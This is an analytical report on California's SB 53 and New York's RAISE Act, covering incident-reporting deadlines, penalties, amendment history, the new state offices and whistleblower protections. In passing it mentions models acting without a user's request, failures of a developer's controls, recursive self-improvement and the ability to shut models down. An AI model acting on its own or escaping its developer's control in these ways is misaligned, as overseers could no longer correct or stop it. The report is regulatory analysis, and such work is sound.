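The second deadline came from the July committee, which doubted that the attorney general, who would have received the reports under that draft, could respond quickly to an emergency. According to the committee's September analysis, a developer that has alerted the police must still send the ordinary report within 15 days. If a company discovered on 3 March that its model had helped someone about to release a pathogen, and the case met the legal definition, it would have to alert an authority by 4 March and report to Cal OES by 18 March.

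SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours to report any incident, while SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies and allows 15 days for everything else. Trade groups still objected that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. That is true, but the initial report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether it was associated with internal use, and the developer may amend it later.

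Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The act encourages developers to report incidents with models below the compute threshold but does not require it. Cal OES and the attorney general can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request.

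From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which the public should also be able to see. The information must be anonymised and aggregated, but with perhaps five companies in the top tier, it may be hard to say much about an incident without revealing whose model it was. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so the early reports could contain little more than counts of incidents.

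The legislature has not amended these rules since it passed them. CounselStack, a legal research service, reproduced the codified incident section in May 2026, and it matches the text Newsom signed.

### Penalties

Only the attorney general can bring an action for civil penalties under the transparency rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. A large frontier developer can face a penalty for four things:

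- failing to publish or send a required document that meets the act's requirements
- making a prohibited false statement
- failing to report an incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

SB 53 allows penalties even if no harm has occurred. This makes it stricter than SB 1047, whose percentage penalties for developers depended on actual harm or an imminent risk. But the amounts are far smaller. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The act does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether a report that is missing for six months counts as one violation or many.

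Private citizens cannot sue for these penalties, although employees can sue over retaliation. SB 53 gives people injured by a model no new claim, but it preserves existing rights and remedies, so they could still sue for negligence.

Smaller frontier developers must publish their basic reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general might be able to use a more general law against smaller ones, since the act preserves other remedies.

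The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reports that the state Department of Justice expected enforcement to cost about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants, and said it could not absorb this. One maximum penalty would cover about six months of the ongoing cost. The department's estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final text assigns to Cal OES.

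### What two developers would have to do

Suppose Company A had revenue of $300 million last year and Company B had $2 billion. Each releases a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the legal threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with a justification | No | Within 30 days |
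| Publish a transparency report at release | Seven basic items | Seven basic items and four summaries about catastrophic risk |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
| Alert an authority to imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
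| Maximum civil penalty under the act | None | $1 million per violation |

Now suppose both companies test their models before release and find that the models give expert-level help with a nerve agent. Company A does not have to publish this or tell Cal OES, because a test result is not a critical safety incident. The act forbids it from claiming publicly that the model is safe in this respect, but sets no penalty if it does. Company B has to summarise the finding in its transparency report and do whatever its framework promised for such a case. If the framework commits it to adding safeguards before release, releasing the model without them would be a violation, but SB 53 doesn't prevent a release that the framework permits.

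Whether a frontier developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. If Company A took in $600 million in 2026, it would have only the light duties for the rest of that year, even after its revenue passed the threshold. It would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, and the act contains no transition period.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that, because obligations begin abruptly at such thresholds, companies might stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the $500 million line. Avoiding the revenue test seems unlikely to work or be worth the trouble. The act adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, which rules out the simplest way of splitting a business, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a framework.

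Staying below the compute threshold is more plausible. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not for one trained with 9 × 10^25. But more compute usually makes a better model, so a frontier developer that stayed below the threshold would give up some performance.

SB 53 mostly does not cover companies that adapt other people's models. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a business that lightly fine-tunes a large open model would not qualify. SB 1047 would have treated a business that adapted someone else's model as a developer if it did enough fine-tuning.

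### How the bill changed between July and September 2025

The bill that the Senate passed 37 to 0 in May 2025 had no transparency requirements, so the unanimous vote is poor evidence of support for the rules that matter most today. That version protected whistleblowers and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academic researchers and start-ups that SB 1047 had also proposed. The signed law keeps the CalCompute part, but it takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

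Senator Scott Wiener announced the change on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presenting the new provisions as drawing on the working group's recommendations. A week later, the Assembly privacy committee strengthened the bill with his agreement. Amendments on 5 September then weakened it in most respects.

| Provision | Draft of 8 July | Committee amendments of 16 July | Signed law |
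|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for the heaviest duties | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Models covered | All of a large developer's foundation models, with exceptions | The same | Frontier models only |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Third-party audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to Cal OES in confidence |
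| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general | Attorney general | The legislature |
| Maximum penalty per violation | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million | $1 million |

The biggest cut was the audit requirement. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the necessary materials. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework and listed any passages too unclear to judge. A summary would have gone to the attorney general within 30 days. The Assembly committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Aware of the objection that there were too few qualified AI auditors, it chose the 2030 start to give the market time to grow. Its September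 analysis says only that the audits and the other provisions were removed "to address opposition concerns".

In July, the committee halved the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. The signed law kept the lower figure, so on paper it covers smaller disasters than the first draft did. But the September text narrowed the kinds of event that count. The July definition of catastrophic risk covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas under the signed law the model has to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human hacker cause $2 billion in damage would have fitted the July definition, but it doesn't clearly fit the final one. The harm must also come from a single incident, whereas the July drafts included a "scheme, or course of conduct".

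Coverage shrank in two ways. First, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million moved developers like Company A from the full set of duties to the light one. Second, the signed law limits the duties to frontier models, a less conspicuous change that may matter more. Under the July draft, once a company had trained one model above 10^26 operations, its duties extended to all its foundation models except those it excluded because they could not pose a material catastrophic risk. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 took less than 10^26 operations to train, the July draft would have covered it as long as OpenAI had trained some larger model, but the signed law does not.

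The July drafts would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. They would also have required the office to send the legislature a plan if it found that smaller companies, or companies well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions instead, and no office has to propose a plan for smaller companies. The legislature kept only a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

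The signed law also lost several smaller disclosures from the July drafts:

- The framework no longer has to go into "specific detail".
- It no longer has to state whether the company can promptly shut down the copies of a model that it controls. This was already a mild version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, because a company could have answered no.
- The transparency report no longer has to give the company's reasons for releasing a model, or describe how much access outside evaluators had and what limits the company placed on them.
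- A company no longer has to tell the state when a model first crosses one of its danger thresholds.

Two other cuts removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

The penalties are where secondary accounts most often go wrong. Some still give $10 million as the maximum under SB 53. That figure comes from the July committee's amendments, which had three tiers:

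- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material danger
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous
- up to $1 million for a violation that was both, and up to $10 million if the company did it again

The signed law replaced the tiers with a single maximum penalty of $1 million. This cut the maximum for the worst repeat offenders by 90%, but raised it a hundredfold for innocent paperwork mistakes. The signed law also removed the July version's 30-day period for correcting violations in the lowest tier. The trade groups called the new maximum excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Since the amount must depend on severity, a court is unlikely to award anything near $1 million for a late document.

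Some changes after July made the bill stronger. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a framework. The signed law adds "comply with" and lists failure to comply as a violation, which leaves less room to argue that a company had implemented its framework in general while ignoring a particular promise. The signed law also adds a yearly review and gives light transparency duties to developers below the revenue line, who had none under the July committee's version.

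Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press), attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry and said the law had traded away safety and liability provisions. The committee's account of the September amendments supports the claim about lobbying. The liability provisions must be those of SB 1047, because neither July draft of SB 53 would have made developers liable for harm.

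The concessions did not win over most of the opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed against the bill on 11 September, and the trade groups behind the joint letter still wanted amendments, although the committee noted that some organisations may not have had time to update their positions. Some objections were out of date. The Chamber of Progress attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", which belonged to SB 1047. In July, SB 53 had a $100 million revenue test. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September.

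### What the text leaves to implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should put the law into practice. It identifies three early choices that will shape the results for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at Cal OES.

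The hardest question is how detailed a framework must be, because nobody has clear authority to answer it. SB 53 lets Cal OES adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules. The attorney general has no power to write rules about frameworks, and the Department of Technology advises only on definitions. The attorney general could publish informal guidance, but a firm answer would have to come from a court case or a new law. The audits cut from the bill would have helped, because one of the auditor's tasks was to identify passages too vague to check.

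Companies have a reason to be vague, since the attorney general can enforce a specific promise but can hardly enforce a general statement of intent. A framework that only mentions all ten topics might not count as compliant, but the act provides no test for this. Publication gives companies a reason to be more specific, because readers can compare their frameworks.

The act requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations on coverage, to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether it will be covered. A company knows its training compute in advance, but outsiders can usually only estimate it. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. Adopting the lower European threshold would bring many more models under the act.

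The volume and quality of incident reports are a practical problem for Cal OES, which has to read every report from developers and can also receive them from anyone with an internet connection. The statute doesn't specify how Cal OES should decide which reports are urgent, or what it should do after reviewing one, beyond allowing it to pass the report on. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is harder now that the definition mostly requires harm to have happened.

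OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, called in August 2026 for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, backed recommendations from his administration that would restore some of that bill's provisions. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority for the state to order an emergency shutdown. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

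These proposals do not change what companies must do today. Baseline standards would settle part of the question about detail, because the state would set the minimum that every company must do.

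## New York's RAISE Act, from the 2025 bill to the 2026 text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, four weeks before SB 53 gained its transparency requirements. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to the final SB 53, because it set a safety standard and banned the release of dangerous models. Both provisions were removed in negotiations with Governor Hochul, and most of the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027 comes from SB 53. The final law still contains some provisions that SB 53 lacks, most importantly an office that can write rules.

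### The bill that passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses approved, applied to any company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, valued at average published cloud prices. Like SB 1047, the bill had no revenue test.

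The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a company uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million to train. The bill would not have covered a small firm that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model, because the firm would still have been far below the $100 million total. The rule mattered mostly for the cheaper models that big developers derive from their own flagships.

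The 2025 bill required a developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a frontier model, to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It banned deployment if an unreasonable risk remained. The ban did not depend on the developer's own judgment of the risk, although MultiState describes it that way, so the attorney general could have sued over a model that its developer sincerely believed was safe. Both rules also applied to a company's internal use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

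The standard was vaguer than SB 1047's, which specified what courts should consider when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It was also narrower than it looks in cases of misuse. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the harm would have counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it. Harm from a release that made an attack easier but still not probable would not have counted.

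The bill also required developers to publish their safety framework, which it called a safety and security protocol, and to show it on request to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. They had 72 hours to report a safety incident, which could be the theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of the company's controls or a model acting without a user's request. Such an event counted even if it hurt no one, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the attorney general could also seek a court order.

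By then, the bill had already lost several provisions. The March 2025 version, which the New York State Senate published under the same title, would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. It also would have protected employees who raised concerns and required a company to write and publish a protocol before it began training its first covered model. Open States, a bill-tracking service, records amendments on 3 and 9 June, and the amended text had none of these provisions. Some early guides do not reflect the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists an annual independent audit among the law's requirements.

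The June amendments also replaced percentage-based penalties with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In March the maximums had been 5% and 15% of the total computing cost of a developer's frontier models. The change lowered the maximums for companies that had spent more than $200 million on computing for these models and raised them for those that had spent between $100 million and $200 million.

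### Hochul's negotiation

The legislature did not formally send the bill to Hochul until 9 December, ten days before she signed it, so the two sides had six months to bargain. MultiState reports that she threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto the bill. She and the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took most of its language from SB 53 and kept several provisions from the June bill.

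Hochul's signing memorandum objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection was fair for "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", which the bill did not define. The agreed text did not define them either, but replaced the safety standard with a list of topics for companies to write about. The new text is more specific about documentation but has no rule on how safe a model must be.

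The memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes at length, lists four agreed changes. Developers would publish frameworks based on standardised criteria, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, and send those reports to a new state office. Under the fourth change, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated outsider had modified could describe the limits of what it knew. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read this as a way to soften liability, because a company could point out what others had controlled. The final statute has no such clause, although it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

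The final text is stricter on incident reporting than the memorandum. As in the June bill, the 72-hour reporting period also starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Without this rule, a developer could have delayed its report by delaying its formal conclusion. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California, and the two sides agreed on maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

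Hochul said that the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), instead stressed the protections that go beyond California's. Both descriptions are accurate, since the two laws share core requirements and New York's adds further duties. Neither mentions that the release ban had been removed.

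The chapter amendment, S8828, passed easily. It cleared the Senate on 28 January, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and the Assembly six weeks later. Although called an amendment, it replaces the entire June text. It also postponed the law's effective date, which had been the ninetieth day after signing. The June text was signed on 19 December, so it was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign S8828 until 27 March. On a literal reading, the June text's ban on releasing dangerous AI models was in force for those eight days.

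| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties, besides compute | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
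| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Officials' access to the unredacted framework | On request | On request | No right in the statute |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

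The June bill was both a safety law and a transparency law, and the amendment removed the safety requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the act's core transparency requirements "largely intact", which is fair as far as publishing a framework goes.

A few changes broadened the law instead. The final law covers smaller disasters and no longer requires that misuse be a probable consequence of the developer's activities. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that this requirement had narrowed the June definition. The final law also has no minimum training cost, so cheaper computing will not shrink its coverage. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold, including some that the June bill would have left out, now have light duties.

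### The final law, duty by duty

The 2026 text defines a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, and most of its duties are the same. Transparency reports must contain the same seven basic items, and large developers must add the same four summaries. The ban on misleading statements and the rules on redaction also match. Davis Polk (2026) advises companies to reuse the procedures they built for California, which should work for much of the law.

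New York requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework on the same ten topics as California. Gluck notes that California asks how a company "approaches" each topic and New York how it "handles" them, but doubts that the difference matters. New York's requirement that the description be "in detail" probably matters more, because California's legislature cut the phrase "specific detail" from SB 53 before passing it. If a company published three vague sentences on outside testing, New York's attorney general could argue that the document did not comply, while California's attorney general would have a harder case.

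**Summaries of risk from internal use.** Large developers must send the new office the same confidential quarterly summaries that Cal OES receives. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, while California requires no such agreement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that companies consider asking for fewer summaries, so the office may receive such requests early on.

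**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of learning of it, while California gives them 15 days to report to Cal OES. Both states require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life. For a model available in both states, developers will in practice have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

A company may know little about an incident after 72 hours, but the report is as brief as California's and the company may amend it later, so the burden is modest. The definition of an incident limits the law more than the deadline does. It is the same as California's and mostly covers events in which someone has already been hurt. If a company's weights are stolen and no one is injured, the company does not have to report the theft at all. The June bill would have required a report if the theft raised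 the risk of critical harm.

The office can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help California, which might otherwise learn of an incident 12 days after New York. From January 2028, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised information on incidents and any recommended changes to the law.

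**Registration and ownership.** California has no equivalent of this duty. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the names under which the company does business, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts for official inquiries. It also covers ownership:

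- A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years.
- A publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%, so in most cases the list would be empty.

Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any other important detail changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

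The statute gives the office no power to refuse a complete statement because it thinks a model is unsafe, although the wording resembles a licence. The office's own penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. The attorney general can add up to $1 million for failing to submit a required document. A company with revenue over $500 million could easily absorb both penalties. The public list may be a stronger incentive to file, since a missing name would be easy to notice.

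**Fees.** Large frontier developers cover the office's direct and indirect costs in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or anything else. The sums should be small for companies of this size. If the office cost $2 million a year, California's estimate for enforcing SB 53, and five developers split it equally, each would pay $400,000. California charges no such fee and pays for enforcement from its own budget.

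The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The grounds are the same as in California, and smaller frontier developers again face no penalty. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

The June bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to comply. Gluck's January 2026 comparison still lists such orders, but the signed text published by the New York State Senate provides only for civil penalties. The act doesn't affect remedies under other laws, so the attorney general may still be able to seek a court order under one of those.

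The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that received $90 million in capital grants from the state in 2025. SB 53 has no academic exemption, but the difference has little practical effect for now because academic projects rarely have the computing power to reach 10^26 operations.

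The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. MultiState suggests that this limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge. The limit excludes very few models, since any model on sale to New Yorkers is covered wherever the company trained it. The most likely exception is an unreleased model that a company builds and uses entirely outside New York. SB 53 could apply to that model, but the RAISE Act would not until the company deployed or used it in New York.

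### What the office could add by rule

The final section of the act lets the office adopt regulations "as needed" to implement it. The office can also consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, such as information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frameworks to the office. Davis Polk notes that any rules would have to go through public notice and comment, so companies would see a draft and could object.

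The most useful rule New York's office could issue would probably define "in detail." The office could list what each of the ten topics must cover, for example by requiring a company to state the numerical result at which it would add safeguards or to name the outside laboratories it uses. Companies would then have to follow what they had written. No official in California has clear authority to define the term, but most developers will want one framework for the whole country, so New York's definition could in practice become the standard in California too.

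Rules could also restore some of what the June bill contained. The office could require companies to submit their frameworks directly, perhaps without redactions, restoring part of the access the attorney general lost. It could also require follow-up reports explaining what caused an incident and what the company changed afterwards. The office might go further and ask for reports of near misses, such as stolen weights that nobody has yet used. It couldn't alter the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but a separate duty to report other events seems to fit the words "additional reporting". A company that disagreed would argue that the office was rewriting the legislature's definition.

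The office could use the disclosure form to ask how much compute each model took to train. This wouldn't need a new rule, because the disclosure statement must already contain "all the information required by the office". The answers would give the state the figure that outsiders now have to estimate, and would show which models the law covers.

The office almost certainly cannot ban model releases by regulation, because a regulation can implement only what is in the act, and the act no longer has a safety standard. It almost certainly cannot require audits either, because a duty to hire an auditor is more than a reporting requirement, but it could make companies disclose more about the outside checks they already use. Only the legislature can change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, because they are in the statute.

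In September 2026, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required something similar, and Newsom's recent proposals include one. Under the RAISE Act, the state's AI oversight office could probably ask a company to report whether it can shut down its models. Forcing the company to build that ability would take a new law, which the office could recommend in its yearly report.

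The value of these powers depends on what one thinks SB 53 lacked. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper that Americans for Responsible Innovation published the month before Hochul signed, criticizes California's law for being hard to update and for setting no minimum for safety. It recommends letting agencies turn good industry practice into binding standards, and it praises the June version of the RAISE Act for requiring reasonable protections and forbidding releases that pose unreasonable risks. New York's final law addresses much of the criticism about updating, at least for disclosure, but not the criticism about minimum safety, because Hochul's amendment removed the provisions the paper praised.

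### What the state has set up since March 2026

The legislature placed the office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. DFS is used to examining companies, collecting confidential filings and writing technical rules, whereas California's reports go to Cal OES, an emergency services agency. DFS has less experience judging whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

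The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who will be deputy director and oversee the start of the law. Gilman is a lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. The hire came late for an office that must be ready to receive incident reports on 1 January.

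DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, called AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET). Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's economic justice division, will lead it, and James was still hiring the rest of the team. DIGIT will receive the filings and can fine companies over registration and fees, while ASSET will bring the cases that carry penalties of up to $3 million. The two offices will need to cooperate closely, because the best evidence that a company has failed to follow its framework may be in a confidential summary that only DIGIT has seen.

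Hochul has also created a state research centre, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes plans for its researchers to study whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results. The centre could supply some of the technical knowledge that DFS lacks. But the RAISE Act gives it no right to test unreleased models, so it would need a company's permission to do so.

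The September and November announcements covered staff, registration and enforcement but included no draft rules. Unless DIGIT publishes some quickly, companies' only guidance on how much their frameworks must contain when the new law takes effect will be the words "in detail".

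## Whistleblower protection in the state laws

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework, but they can't see whether the company follows it. If managers skip a promised test, the public documents may not show it. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, and companies write the confidential summaries that the states' agencies receive. Employees are often the only people who could know about a skipped test, and SB 53's findings accordingly list whistleblower protections among the "key instruments to increase transparency".

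Employees also have strong reasons to stay quiet. According to a December 2025 report in the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders told a Senate committee in September 2024 that OpenAI staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said they could not reveal the agreement either.

### What SB 53 gives safety staff

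SB 53 added a short chapter to California's Labor Code that protects "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to evaluate or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It is still unclear how many people this includes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only the part of it that handles catastrophic risk. According to the analysis, most staff whose work touches on AI safety will probably qualify, but a court may have to settle the question.

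A covered employee at any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may report two things:

- activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law
- a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which include the duty of a large frontier developer to follow its own framework

SB 53 protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" the report, even if it turns out to be wrong. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Reports to journalists aren't protected. Neither are reports to Cal OES, which is odd because that agency receives the companies' own incident reports.

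The chapter defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the rest of SB 53. Its definition covers risks from any foundation model, so a researcher at a frontier developer could report a danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Companies may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent such a report. SB 53 does not specifically address agreements that take back an employee's shares, but enforcing one against a covered employee for reporting to the attorney general would arguably break this rule. Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a permanent workplace notice (with equivalent notice to new and remote staff) or by sending a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges.

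Large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. Sharing the reports matters most when middle managers are at fault, because the board would otherwise hear about a problem such as a skipped test only from the managers responsible.

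The Institute for Law & AI describes some weaknesses in the channel. An employee can use it on a good-faith belief, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, so someone with an honest hunch could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under the chapter. A company may be able to identify the employee easily if only a few dozen people have access to the relevant information, and SB 53 doesn't forbid it from trying. The law also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel.

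Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Existing law already requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The institute's criticism that the outside channels lack any confidentiality requirement is therefore too harsh on the hotline.

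### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If a developer fired a researcher three weeks after a report and cited a reorganisation, a plausible explanation wouldn't be enough. The company would need evidence such as a list of planned cuts that predates the report.

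The employee can also ask for a quick court order, for example to stop a dismissal. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would make other covered employees afraid to speak up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins the case can recover attorney's fees.

It is less certain whether whistleblowers can recover money under SB 53. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025), a researcher at Princeton, objects that the chapter doesn't spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it lets companies force disputes into arbitration. Luskin expects long litigation over what employees can recover. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a whistleblower could win damages under the existing Labor Code. SB 53 gives that reading some support, because its remedies add to those in other state laws.

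The main deterrent to retaliation is the employee's own lawsuit, because the state's penalty is small. The institute puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, under the general Labor Code. SB 53's $1 million maximum applies to the transparency rules, not to retaliation, so a large developer could be fined a hundred times more for publishing a defective report than for firing the employee who pointed out the defect.

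### The September 2025 amendments and the criticism of them

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected far more people than the final law. According to the San Francisco Public Press, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified until amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines. SB 1047 had also covered contractors. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes made in response to opposition. Wiener's office declined to say who took part in the negotiations, and Wiener told the newspaper that he couldn't recall the details.

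The strongest complaint is that contractors are excluded. AI companies often use them for safety work such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Outside firms that evaluate models get no protection either, although SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use such firms. The Public Press compared federal whistleblower laws and found that those for the aviation, car and rail industries do cover contractors.

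The text of SB 53 doesn't support the newspaper's other main claim, that apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt. The requirement of actual death, injury or loss appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which employees are covered. The law separately sets out what those employees are protected for reporting, including a danger that hasn't materialised and any violation of the transparency rules, such as a skipped test, even if no one is ever hurt.

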